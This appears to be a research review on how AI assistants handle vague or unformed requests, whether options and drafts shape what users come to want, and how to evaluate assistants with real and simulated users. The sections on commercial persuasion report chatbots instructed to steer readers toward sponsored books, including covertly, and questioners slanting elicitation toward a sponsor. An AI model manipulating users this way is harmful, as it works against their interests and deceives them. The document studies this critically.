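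Li and colleagues tested how much a model's earlier replies harm its final answer. In 2,973 conversations, they replaced every earlier reply from the model with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the effect was concentrated in certain replies. Among 237 conversations that had gone badly, 63.7 per cent contained at least one reply whose replacement improved the result. Some of these improvements could have come from trying again, but on a smaller set of conversations with one model, replacing a reply helped more than replaying the conversation unchanged.

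An assistant could therefore guard against this by restating what the user wants before revising its answer. Laban and colleagues had the simulated user repeat all the earlier details in each message, which recovered some but not all of the lost performance. Telling the model to expect missing details improved results by only about 1 per cent. The researchers advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to gather their requirements into one message and start a new chat.

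### Why models answer instead of asking

The most common explanation is that developers train models on single replies, and a complete answer earns a higher reward than a question. Su and Cardie suggest this, as do Zhang and colleagues in their work on VagueBench. In the CollabLLM example about splitting a text file, the judge preferred the reply that guessed to the one that asked, which shows how such training could discourage questions.

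The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. Models ask questions far more often after training that rewards good questions or includes examples of them, and bigger models do not clearly ask more than smaller ones. *Found in Conversation* (2026) also reports that training can largely close the performance gap between requests given in one message and requests spread over several, even when the model learns what to answer only from its own behaviour on complete requests. This suggests that the models already had most of the necessary skill.

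None of this proves that rewards for single replies caused the habit, because new training can change a behaviour whatever its origin. Models might also have picked up the habit from the text they first trained on, where a question is often followed by an answer. A more direct test would train copies of one model on the same requests, rewarding some for the immediate reply and others for how the whole conversation turns out, and compare how often they ask clarifying questions. CollabLLM ran part of this test, but compared its model with one that had already had its ordinary training.

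*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) offers another explanation, that models misunderstand what users mean. It proposes using a second model to rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions, and reports that this greatly reduces the loss. It also argues that larger models alone will not solve the problem. The two explanations are compatible, since a model that has learned to answer immediately has little chance to detect a misunderstanding.

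Some of this guessing may also be justified, since guessing can be better than asking when a wrong answer wastes only a few seconds of the user's time. Most of these tests don't measure how much a question burdens the user, so they can't show whether the assistant should have asked.

### Users who have no hidden answer

Nearly all these tests give the user a fixed answer that the assistant could uncover, so they cover underspecified requests but not unformed needs. Zhang and colleagues built VagueBench from complete requests and discarded those with too little detail, which would probably have excluded the photographer's message. Laban and colleagues' simulated users always make their main aim clear in the first message, and every logic problem about Alice has a set of questions that settles it.

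Such a set may not exist for the photographer. If she hasn't decided whether she wants company, an assistant that has learned to ask until nothing is missing could keep questioning her without getting closer to a plan. To avoid this, it would have to recognise from her replies that she doesn't have an answer yet.

The nearest evidence again comes from Twenty Questions, where the answerer could say "partially" or "not applicable" as well as yes or no. Several of the stronger models did well even though many of their questions had no clear yes or no answer, apparently because these replies still helped them narrow the possibilities. But the object in the game stays the same, while the photographer who says she partly wants company may still be making up her mind.

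## Do options and drafts change what the user comes to want?

What the assistant shows the photographer while she is still making up her mind may affect what she decides. Suppose it shows her a month of phone exercises and she likes them. She may have leaned that way all along and only needed to see them written out. Or she may want them because they were what she saw, and she would have liked a month of Sunday walks just as much. The argument for offering options treats her reaction as evidence of what she already wanted, but in the second case it partly reflects what the assistant chose to show her. *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026), which examines people designing health interfaces with generative AI, warns against reading the results as plain evidence of what users prefer.

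### Discovering a preference or constructing one

People often construct a preference while answering a question about it, according to the research reviewed by Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*. In one experiment, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, gamblers compared two bets:

- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24
- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5

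Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when people named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88 per cent asked more for the second, including 87 per cent of those who had chosen the first. People seem to focus on the size of the prize when naming a price and on the odds when choosing. If they were reporting a preference they already had, both methods should have given the same ranking.

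Because the two bets are equally valuable on average, a small influence could easily change which one people choose. The experiment doesn't show that a method of asking can make people want something they dislike. Later researchers also eliminated such reversals in markets with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic applies the idea of constructed preferences to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, as the photographer's is now. After a few walks and a month of taking pictures, she would probably be harder to sway.

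Researchers could tell discovery from construction by varying which plan people try first. They might ask 200 people who are thinking of taking up photography to try all three plans for a week each, with half starting with the phone exercises and half with the Sunday group. If people are discovering what they were already disposed to want, about the same share of each half should settle on the phone exercises. If 60 per cent of those who started with the phone exercises settle on them, and 35 per cent of the others do, the order decided the outcome for at least a quarter of the participants. Everyone has to try all three plans, because someone who stops at the first may never reach the one she would have preferred.

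This comparison works only for groups, since nobody can observe what the photographer would have wanted if she had started elsewhere. Simulated users can't answer the question either if, like those of Kim and colleagues, they can only discover wishes they were given in advance. Even if the photographer's preference lasts a week and matches what she does, it could still be a constructed one.

Helping someone construct a preference isn't necessarily bad. Slovic describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that a doctor who explains treatments is helping to construct the patient's preferences, and should do so consciously and without dominating the patient. An assistant is in a similar position. If it suggests phone photography and the photographer comes to love it, she is worse off only if another plan would have suited her better.

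### Fixation on what people see first

In design research, "fixation" means sticking to an early idea or example without exploring others. Dow, Glassco and colleagues (2010), in *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy*, had 33 people, mostly students, design web advertisements for a magazine. Each person made five trial versions and a final one. One group received feedback after every version. The other made three before receiving any feedback, then two more. Both groups had the same total time and amount of feedback.

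| Measure | One after another | In parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per million showings of the final ad | 397.9 | 445.0 |
| Expert rating of the final ad (out of 50) | 21.7 | 24.4 |
| Similarity among one person's ads (higher means more alike) | 3.25 | 2.78 |
| Gain in confidence (points on a 20-point scale) | 0.4 | 2.5 |

One person who worked on one version at a time said, "I pretty much stuck with the same idea". A user who keeps correcting an assistant's single draft may also stick with its first idea. But these results are less solid than they look. If each showing of an ad counts as a separate trial, chance would produce a gap in clicks this large about one time in five. The analysis of similarity also treated nearly 15,000 judgements as separate evidence, although they concerned the work of only 33 people. A later study, *Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during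 engineering design*, also favoured working in parallel. Its participants seemed largely unaware of the benefits, so asking users which method they liked might not reveal those benefits.

Those designers made their own alternatives. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a machine supplies the alternatives. They gave 60 people with some experience of visual design 20 minutes to sketch characters for a chatbot. Everyone first saw an example, a robot with 14 features that raters could later look for in the sketches. Twenty people worked unaided, 20 could use Google's image search and 20 could use the 2023 version of Midjourney, an AI image generator.

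The study estimates that a typical sketch repeated about 3.3 of the robot's features when people worked unaided, 4.6 with image search and 4.9 with Midjourney. The difference between image search and Midjourney is too small to rely on, so the increase may come from looking at pictures rather than from using AI. The study also reports that Midjourney led to fewer and less varied ideas, but it puts the probability of a drop at only 76 per cent for number and 86 per cent for variety.

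The participants' prompts were part of the problem. About 44 per cent repeated words from the written brief, such as "kind" and "caring", and 44 per cent of the resulting images were humanoid robots much like the example. One participant stopped getting robots by typing "goddess", but then drew three women's faces that closely resembled Midjourney's pictures. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this fixation displacement. Similarly, an assistant might talk the photographer out of buying a camera, only for her to become just as attached to the phone exercises it suggested.

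Research with a newer model suggests that the order in which an assistant presents ideas and images matters. In *Exploration vs. Fixation* (Wen, Phung and colleagues, 2025), 24 people made posters with ChatGPT and with the researchers' own system, HAICo, both using GPT-5. Before making any image, HAICo shows a grid of short ideas from distant subjects, such as mythology and internet memes. People explored an average of 2.88 distinct ideas with HAICo and 2.04 with ChatGPT. Raters scored HAICo's posters higher for novelty (3.22 out of 5, compared with 2.41) but not reliably higher for usefulness. The two systems differed in many other ways, so the grid may not be the only cause of these results.

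An assistant still influences users when it offers them more options. One person said of HAICo's suggestions, "I would never have thought of it in that direction", and two felt that they were curating the system's ideas more than having their own. Participants in *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025) said that AI suggestions took them past their first ideas. An assistant can therefore help people move past one idea but leave them attached to another. All the participants were working to a brief, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about what someone comes to want from a hobby.

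### How easily the user can see it

A polished draft steers the photographer by giving her a single plan to revise. If it begins "I'm assuming you want better pictures from the phone you have", she can see that the assistant chose to focus on the phone, though she may not think of the alternatives. If the draft doesn't state that assumption, a full month of exercises may look like the natural answer to her question.

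A narrow option set is harder to notice. If the assistant offers a user a compact camera, a second-hand camera and a clip-on lens for her phone, she makes a real choice among them and may feel that the decision was hers, but she may not notice that all three are things to buy.

Steering is probably hardest to notice in a leading question, because the user's own answer becomes the reason for the recommendation. If the assistant asks whether she cares more about a camera's weight or its battery life, she can truthfully say weight, and a recommendation for a light camera then seems to come from her. In the smart-lock experiment described earlier, people accepted more faulty recommendations when the fault concerned something the assistant had asked about. An overview meant to help her explore has a similar weakness, because she can't tell which subjects it has left out.

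This order is a judgement about what each reply shows her, and no experiment has compared all three. It counts in favour of a committed answer with a stated assumption, which may steer her strongly but does so openly.

### When a company gains from the choice

So far the assistant has had no reason to prefer one plan, but a company that sells cameras or takes a commission on them does. Someone who asked for a particular model would notice if the assistant pushed another, but the photographer has no settled choice to compare with its suggestion. That probably makes people like her especially valuable to advertisers.

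*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how far a chatbot can shift what people choose. In two experiments, 2,012 people who regularly read ebooks each picked a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search engine, and others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they identified as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

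| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book (%) | Detection score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, ranked near the top | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Chatbot, shown first but described neutrally | 26.8 | 3.6 |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2 | 17.9 |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 | 35.1 |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7 | 9.5 |

The persuasive chatbot would lead about 388 more people per thousand to pick a sponsored book than the search engine would. If a seller paid a hypothetical £5 for each such choice, the company would earn an extra £1,940 per thousand users. The size of the effect didn't reliably differ between the five models.

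Showing sponsored books first made little difference, so most of the effect came from what the chatbot wrote. Its descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. People chose sponsored books most often in conversations where the chatbot added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. The experiment didn't control which of these tactics the models used, so it can't establish that each one worked. But an assistant could give the photographer three plans and still steer her toward the camera by describing it warmly and adding "if you don't mind strangers" to the Sunday group.

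Salvi and colleagues then offered everyone a choice between the book and a dollar. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again, the share keeping theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot. The researchers take this as a sign of genuine conviction. Because the books the chatbot promoted were chosen at random, the result also shows that sticking with a choice is poor evidence that someone was always inclined to make it. However, giving up a dollar is a mild test, and choosing a novel matters less than choosing how to spend one's weekends.

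A company could also influence the choice before any recommendation appears. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, simulated shoppers choosing between two products. Each shopper answered one question from a model, and a separate recommender, which wasn't told which product was sponsored, chose the product. In one example, headphones A are better on one feature, headphones B are more comfortable, and their batteries are equally good. The model's question is whether comfort or battery life matters more to the shopper. A shopper who cares mainly about the feature on which A is better, and a little about comfort, truthfully answers "comfort". The recommender then picks B, which is worth 0.53 to this shopper, although A is worth 0.76.

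In 40 test cases, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40 per cent of the time after a neutral question. That rose to 70 per cent when the questioner was told to ask about the sponsor's strength and not its rival's. The slanted question left shoppers worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. Telling the questioner only that the platform would benefit, while asking it to stay helpful, did not change any of the recommender's choices. That is mildly reassuring, but the test used one questioning model and fictional shoppers.

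### OpenAI's rule against an agenda

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells the assistant not to pursue "its own agenda beyond helping the user". The assistant also may not adopt goals of its own, such as generating revenue or upselling for OpenAI or another provider of language models. Both rules are at the document's highest level, which developers and users cannot override. In one example, a user on the free plan asks about upgrading but says money is tight. The assistant should compare the plans and say the free one may be enough.

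The rule makes more sense as a rule about what guides the selection than as a ban on all influence. No assistant could follow such a ban, because even a neutral list has to leave things out. We could then test whether an assistant follows the rule by changing who benefits and keeping the user the same, as Li did by switching the sponsorship from one product to the other. The assistant has an agenda if the photographer's three plans change when a camera shop starts paying commission. An assistant whose plans stay the same may still influence her greatly, but not for the shop's benefit.

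An assistant could pass this test and still steer her badly. It might offer three cameras only because most of what it learned about starting photography came from buying guides. It would then nudge everyone who asks in the same direction. *FocusGen* (2026) cites research in which access to a language model improved individuals' creative work but made different people's work more alike. The rule against an agenda doesn't address this, so an assistant also needs to check whether its options are too narrow.

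The rule also allows for other companies' interests. In another of OpenAI's examples, the assistant is right to comply when a shop tells it not to bring up other stores' products and to steer customers towards the shop's own. If the photographer asks a camera shop's assistant what she should get, it could follow every rule and never mention the Sunday group, though she can at least see that it is the shop's assistant. OpenAI makes a stronger promise for ChatGPT and its other products, that it will never use its own hidden instructions to compromise the assistant's objectivity.

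### What could protect the user

Offering contrasting options helps only if the assistant describes them evenly. The readers in the book experiment had other books to choose from, and most still took a sponsored one when the chatbot argued for it. For the photographer, the assistant could describe each plan at the same length and under the same four headings: cost, time, company and main drawback. Anyone checking the assistant could then look for sponsored plans with longer descriptions or milder drawbacks. At least one option should involve buying nothing.

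An assistant can also leave a first draft rough so that the user has more to decide. In *Drag or Traction* (2026), Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues gave six designers AI output that was deliberately broken up, delayed or ambiguous. Some found this liberating, and others found it slowed them down. The study is too small to show that rough output reduces fixation. Someone who wants a plan for Saturday would also find such output irritating.

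There is only weak evidence that stating the reasons for a selection helps. Warnings and "Sponsored" labels lowered the share of people choosing sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, which could be chance, and some models presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. True reasons can also mislead. An AI judge checked 20 of Li's slanted conversations and found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer. The slant showed up only in a separate check of what the question covered. The assistant would therefore help more by saying what it left out: "These are all things to buy. I can also suggest ways to start for free."

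Salvi and colleagues suggest requiring companies to separate recommendations from commercial aims. That separation would have to cover the assistant's questions too, because the recommender in the simulated shop had no information about the sponsor and still favoured its product. Asking a neutral question at the start is also better than correcting a slanted one later. Li added a safety check that asked a second, neutral question whenever the first left too much doubt, and 60 per cent of the slanted cases needed it. The final choices were no better than if the assistant had asked the neutral question first.

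Finally, the photographer should be able to reject everything without explaining why. None of these experiments tested such an option on its own. People do seem willing to depart from what a system suggests when that is easy, since HAICo's users changed at least one suggested setting in about 75 per cent of their revisions. But if the assistant has shown her only cameras, she may take "none of these" to mean that photography isn't for her. The button for rejecting everything should therefore lead to a different kind of suggestion, perhaps with the label "None of these, show me a way to start without buying anything".

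## How to test which behaviour serves the user

A common way to test an assistant is to send it a request and compare its reply with a correct answer fixed in advance. The photographer hadn't settled what she wanted when she wrote her message, so the ranking of assistants would depend on which answer the tester chose. If the tester chose a guide to phone pictures, an assistant that guessed she wanted phone help would get full marks, and one that asked her a question would get none. The same guess would get no marks if the tester chose the Sunday group instead.

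Researchers on exploratory search faced this problem twenty years ago. Marchionini (2006) wrote in *Exploratory search systems workshop*, a call for papers, that the field had no framework for evaluating such systems, and called this "arguably the single most pressing issue" in developing them. The search blog The Noisy Channel quotes Marchionini and the workshop's co-organisers, Ryen White and Gheorghe Muresan, describing an exploratory problem as "open-ended, persistent, and multi-faceted". Each property makes testing harder, because an open-ended problem has no single correct answer, a persistent one continues after the session, and a multi-faceted one may need several results. *Evaluating exploratory search systems* (White, Marchionini and Muresan, 2008) says that people cope with a poorly defined problem by sending many queries and following links selectively, so a test that lowers the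 score for every extra query would penalise them for it.

### What each measure misses

Task success is most useful as a measure when the task has an end that can be checked, but even then its result can differ from the user's own judgement. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop. Their test, τ-bench, counts a conversation as a success if the company's database ends up in exactly the right state. People thought the assistant had succeeded in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed this check, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33 per cent of those that passed. These customers had written instructions about what they wanted. Checking whether the photographer bought something would be even less informative.

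Scoring assistants on how few turns and minutes they take favours quick ones, which suits someone with a birthday to photograph on Saturday. It would also favour an assistant that got the photographer to buy a camera before she had heard of the Sunday group.

Satisfaction is easy to ask about, but it can be lower or higher than success warrants. Searchers who struggle can be dissatisfied even when they find what they were after, according to *Struggling and Success in Web Search* (Odijk, White and colleagues, 2015). In the smart-lock experiment, by contrast, people who had answered questions were more satisfied and accepted more faulty recommendations. *Examining the generalizability of the User Engagement Scale (UES) in exploratory search* argues that satisfaction does not adequately capture exploratory search. In its study, 381 people rated six aspects of the experience, including novelty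 and how involved they felt. These ratings describe the session more fully, but they can't show whether the photographer ended up with the right plan.

A better measure is how well the result fits the user's final aim. Researchers could ask her later what she wants, then have raters judge whether the result serves that aim. But the assistant may have shaped her aim, so a good fit may partly reflect the assistant's influence.

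Researchers can also measure how specific the need became. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) have the assistant rank 15 possible tasks after every turn, in a separate thread so that the list can't affect the conversation. They track the correct task's rank and, for models that give confidence scores, the entropy of those scores. An assistant can end up confident and right, confident and wrong, right by luck, or uncertain. This method measures the assistant's uncertainty, not the user's. To measure the user's, the photographer could write down what she wants before and after the session, and raters could count how many details she had settled, such as cost, time and company. But the count would also rise if a leading question had pushed her into choosing a light camera.

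A short test of what a user learned about cameras would indicate how well she could judge the next recommendation. But a user buying one as a present for her nephew might learn nothing about them and still get what she needed.

Measuring regret a week or two later gives her time to try the plan. But she can't regret missing a walking group she has never heard of. People also tend to stand by their choices, as readers did in the experiment with sponsored books.

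### When a long session is a good sign

Hassan, White and colleagues (2014), in *Struggling or Exploring?*, sampled 3,000 long sessions from the logs of the Bing search engine, each with at least three different queries on one subject. Outside judges read the sessions and classed 40 per cent as exploring, 36 per cent as struggling to find something, and 23 per cent as exploring with some struggle. Exploring sessions averaged 4.50 queries and struggling sessions 4.36, a difference that could be due to chance. But the judges considered more than three quarters of the exploring sessions successful, compared with fewer than half of the struggling ones. A developer who treated every long session as a failure would misjudge at least 30 successful explorations in every 100 sessions.

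The queries were more revealing. Exploring searchers moved away from their first query, while struggling searchers kept rewording it. One struggling searcher asked in several ways whether tax software lasts more than a year. One exploring searcher went from career advice to articles on employment and then to what a résumé is. Exploring searchers also tended to spend longer on the pages they opened.

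Something similar is probably true in a chat. The photographer is probably struggling if she writes "cheaper", then "cheaper than that", then "not that brand". She is probably exploring if she asks about phones, then light, then what happens on a photo walk. But the judges could not ask the searchers what they were doing, and the judges' agreement on the two labels was 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Athukorala and colleagues avoided that uncertainty by setting the tasks themselves, and exploration still took longer. A study of assistants should therefore record how much time people spend and ask them whether it was useful.

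### How user simulators work

Testing with people is slow and expensive. One alternative is to simulate them, and the 2006 call for papers already listed simulated searchers among its topics. A modern user simulator is usually a language model given a description of a user and a goal. It replies to each of the assistant's messages as that user might, until it ends the conversation or reaches a limit on turns. A program or another language model then scores the conversation.

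The simplest simulated user has a fixed goal. Sekulić (2024), in *Clarification and User Simulation in Mixed-Initiative Conversational Search*, built one that takes a written description of an information need, answers the search system's questions and gives feedback on its responses. For example, a simulated photographer might know from the start that she wants better pictures of her nephew and say so when asked. She could represent someone with an ambiguous or underspecified request, but not someone with an unformed need.

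Other simulated users have goals that develop during the conversation. In one of Dai and colleagues' examples, the true task is to buy a toy excavator for a small child, but the user begins with "I need something to keep him busy". After each exchange, a language model that knows the true task updates the user's current intention. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) describes taking a complete request as the last message and inventing earlier wishes that could have led to it. The original answer checker can then score the final answer. Kim and colleagues' simulator, which uses a tree of undiscovered wishes, works similarly. In all three cases, the researchers choose the final goal before the first message, so a simulated photographer whose final goal is phone pictures can never find out that she would rather have company.

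A simulated user can also change her mind. *AgentChangeBench* (2025) has 315 customer-service tasks in which the user switches goals in a scripted order, often announcing the switch. The photographer's script might have her say in her fourth message, "Forget the camera, I'd like to meet people." This tests whether the assistant adapts to her new goal, but she would say the same thing whatever it had shown her. To simulate someone who changes or abandons her goal because of what she sees, researchers would need to know how seeing a plan affects what people want, which is what they are trying to find out.

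A simulated user's unplanned change of mind may be a simulator error. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) reports that simulators often fail to keep to the goal in their instructions. If a simulated photographer gives up on the camera in favour of the Sunday group, that may be why.

### How well simulators match real people

For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine models on either a maths problem or a document such as an email. The people rated the assistants. Simulated users then did the same tasks, and GPT-4o rated the assistants in those conversations. The table shows how closely the two sets of ratings agreed on which assistants were better, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

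| Simulated user | Agreement, maths tutoring | Agreement, document writing |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| With a detailed profile of a real person | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The profiles also made the simulated users less wordy. In maths tutoring, people wrote an average of 15.5 words per message, compared with nearly 90 for the basic simulators and 23.5 for the one with a profile. A simulated conversation cost about ten cents, while a real one cost five or six dollars.

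These are good results for ranking assistants, but they rest on averages for 27 groups of conversations, such as one model's tutoring on problems of one difficulty. With so few groups, the true figure for documents could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.85. Individual experiences varied far more. When two people used the same assistant to write on the same topic, their ratings of the conversation differed by more than one point out of ten in 41.9 per cent of cases.

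The profiles raise a bigger problem for unformed needs. Dou and colleagues extracted them from the finished conversations, so the simulated user has preferences from the first message, such as those about tone and formality, that a real person may have worked out while writing. The real users had also answered at least six questions about their document before using the assistant, so many of them probably already had a fair idea of what they wanted.

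Newer comparisons in customer service are less favourable to simulators. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks as human customers. The assistant succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated users, who were more cooperative and tended to supply their details at once. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on a combined index of similarity to people, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

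*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with simulated users can both underestimate and overestimate how often an assistant succeeds with real people. On tasks where the assistant had failed in all five runs with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs, it succeeded with people only 39.0 per cent of the time. Some of this gap would appear even with a perfect simulator, because five runs give only a rough idea of how hard a task is. But changing the model that played the user moved the success rate on the full set of shopping tasks from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent. The average error in the simulated results was 20.3 percentage points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English.

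Better instructions don't easily fix such differences. *AutoSim* (2026) reports that simulated searchers wrote 37.5 words per message where real ones wrote 12.8, although they agreed well with human assessors about which results were relevant. Even when the simulated searchers were asked for short messages or given real ones as examples, a program could still tell their sessions from real ones. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions based on their findings, its similarity index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares 24 simulators with people in coding and writing, and finds that the simulators lack some kinds of human behaviour and show others that people don't.

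Researchers may not notice when a user simulator is faulty. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) replayed real sessions in which people had made things like web apps and games with an assistant. They planted ten faults in the simulated users, such as approving broken work or favouring one assistant. Four earlier evaluation methods caught at most six of the ten, and none caught the favouritism. The researchers' own method caught all ten, but they had designed it with those gaps in mind. When they applied it to six simulators, none was best on every measure. The SimulatorArena simulator's ranking of assistants came closest to the reference ranking, while the researchers' own simulator behaved most like the people it copied.

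The method also lowers a simulated user's score for replacing the original goal. That makes sense for a user building a web app, but it would penalise a simulated photographer who sensibly switched from asking about cameras to asking about walks.

These flaws would affect some of the four behaviours more than others. A simulated user who answers every question politely makes an assistant that asks questions look better than it is, since real people sometimes ignore them, and one who reads three 400-word plans without getting tired does the same for an assistant that shows options. Simulators are useful for finding obvious faults and comparing similar assistants, but these biases make them a poor way to choose between asking and showing.

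### Quick ratings and language-model judges

Using a language model to judge conversations introduces its own bias. Zhou, Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations that people had rated, on scales with three to five options. GPT-5.1 scored the assistant 1.11 points higher than people did on how human it seemed, and 0.83 points higher on whether they would use it again. Its ratings of task success were slightly lower than people's.

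A judge that is equally generous to every assistant would not change their ranking. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings of real conversations agreed closely with people's across the 27 groups, at 0.83 for maths tutoring and 0.89 for documents. But the assistants in their study all had similar roles. When one assistant asks questions and another gives an answer, a judge of "interactivity" may favour the one that asks, because asking questions is a large part of what it scores.

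Suppose an evaluation adds the share of people who get a suitable plan to an interactivity score between 0 and 1. An assistant that commits to an answer helps 60 per cent of people and scores 0.2 for interactivity, for a total of 0.8. One that asks three questions helps 50 per cent and scores 0.8, for a total of 1.3. The second assistant scores much higher overall although it helps fewer people. CollabLLM's reward included a judged interactivity score, so its training could have encouraged questions even when they didn't help the user.

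Having users rate a session as soon as it ends avoids relying on the machine judge, but they won't have tried the plan yet. They may rate the session highly because answering three questions made them feel understood, or because receiving a polished month of exercises made the job feel done. Researchers can test for this by checking whether early ratings predict later results within each group. If people in the question group give higher ratings but are no better off two weeks later, the ratings reflect how the session felt.

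### A study with people who have real needs

To find out which behaviour serves which need, researchers should recruit people who already have something on their minds, such as adults who expect to ask for advice in the next week about a hobby, a course, a present or a room they want to redecorate.

Two days before the session, each participant writes the request they would send to an assistant. They also write, for the researchers only, what a good result would be, and answer that second question again just before the session. Two people then classify each case independently, before anyone assigns the participant to a group, and settle disagreements with a third:

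- The need is **unformed** if the participant says they don't know what result they want, or if their two statements differ in their main aim.
- The request is **ambiguous** if the statements agree but the words also fit a different meaning.
- The request is **underspecified** if the statements agree and the words have only one meaning, but the assistant would need more details.

They apply the rules in this order. People whose requests are already complete do not take part. Writing down a desired result may itself help someone work out what they need. Every participant does it, so the comparison stays fair, but the groups may differ less than they would in ordinary use.

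The researchers then randomise the participants within each class to one of four assistants, all built on the same model, for up to 20 minutes:

- The first asks up to three questions, one at a time, always accepts "I'm not sure", and then gives a plan.
- The second shows three contrasting plans of equal length under the same headings, including one that costs nothing, and develops whichever the person picks.
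- The third gives one plan with its assumption in the first line, and starts again if the person corrects it.
- The fourth is adaptive. After each message it decides whether to ask, show, commit or give an overview of the field.

Right after the session, participants rate their satisfaction, write down what they now want, take a short test on the subject and say whether the time was well spent. A language model scores each conversation for interactivity so the researchers can compare its scores with the later results.

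Two weeks later, participants say what they now want, before anyone reminds them of the plan. Everyone with the same kind of request then sees the same catalogue of alternatives. Someone who got only phone exercises now learns about the Sunday group, so she can compare the two. Each person then chooses between a $20 voucher for continuing with the plan and one for something else in the catalogue.

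The main outcome is lasting fit. A participant has it if she chooses to continue and two raters who don't know which assistant she used agree that the plan serves what she now wants. Giving up photography also counts if she says that the session helped her decide and that she would make the same decision again. The assistant may still have influenced her taste, but she will have seen the alternatives.

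### How many people it would take

For comparing two groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people with a lasting fit, z₁ depends on the accepted risk of a false alarm, and z₂ depends on the chance of detecting a real difference. Nobody has measured lasting fit, so the shares used here, 50 per cent for the weaker behaviour and 65 per cent for the stronger, are assumptions. Four groups allow six comparisons, and dividing a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm among them gives z₁ = 2.64. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference gives z₂ = 0.84. The formula then gives 12.11 × 0.4775 / 0.0225 = 257 people in each group.

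The study needs four groups for each of three kinds of need, or 12 in all. If 20 per cent of people drop out before the second measurement, each group has to start with 322.

| Lasting fit in the two groups | People finishing, per group | People finishing, in total | People starting, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 140 | 1,680 | 2,100 |
| 50% and 65% | 257 | 3,084 | 3,864 |
| 50% and 60% | 594 | 7,128 | 8,916 |

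Misclassifying people would raise the number of participants needed. Suppose a fifth of the people classified as having unformed needs knew what they wanted, and the choice of assistant made no difference to them. A 15-point difference would shrink to 12 points, and each group would need 409 people instead of 257. Finding enough participants may be even harder. If one person in five has an unformed need, the researchers would have to screen 6,440 people to find 1,288 of them.

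The study should also test whether the best behaviour depends on the need. Options might beat questions by 15 points when needs are unformed but have no advantage when requests are underspecified. With 257 people per group, a single test has only about a two in three chance of detecting that 15-point contrast, and about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 20-point one.

Paying 3,864 people for 50 minutes each would cost $64,400 at the $20 an hour that Dou and colleagues paid. Vouchers for the 3,084 who finish would bring the total to about $126,000, excluding screening and raters. The same number of simulated conversations would cost less than $400. Simulated users can't choose a voucher two weeks later, but they could help the researchers check beforehand that each assistant behaves as intended.

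### What would count against each position

| Position | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Ask questions first | Questions lead to no better fit than a committed answer, even for underspecified requests, where people usually know the missing details |
| Show several options | People with unformed needs do no better with options than with questions, or prefer the options at first but abandon their plans more often two weeks later |
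| Give one answer and state the assumption | People given one answer have a worse fit, and many have followed a plan based on a wrong assumption without correcting it |
| Help the user explore | The adaptive assistant gives overviews to people with unformed needs, but they do no better than people who got options or a single answer |

Failing to detect a difference is not enough to conclude that one behaviour is "no better" than another. If two groups of 257 both reach 50 per cent, the true difference could plausibly be as large as about 12 points either way, allowing for six comparisons. That result would rule out a 15-point advantage but not a 10-point one.

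The test of whether exploring serves users is the weakest, because the adaptive assistant can also do other things. A fifth group whose assistant only helps people explore would test this directly, but it would raise the number of comparisons from six to ten, so the study would need to start with 5,310 people.

The adaptive assistant has to work out what kind of need each person has and may get that wrong, so it should also beat the best of the other three overall. If one simple behaviour worked best for all three kinds of need, an assistant would have little reason to tell the needs apart.
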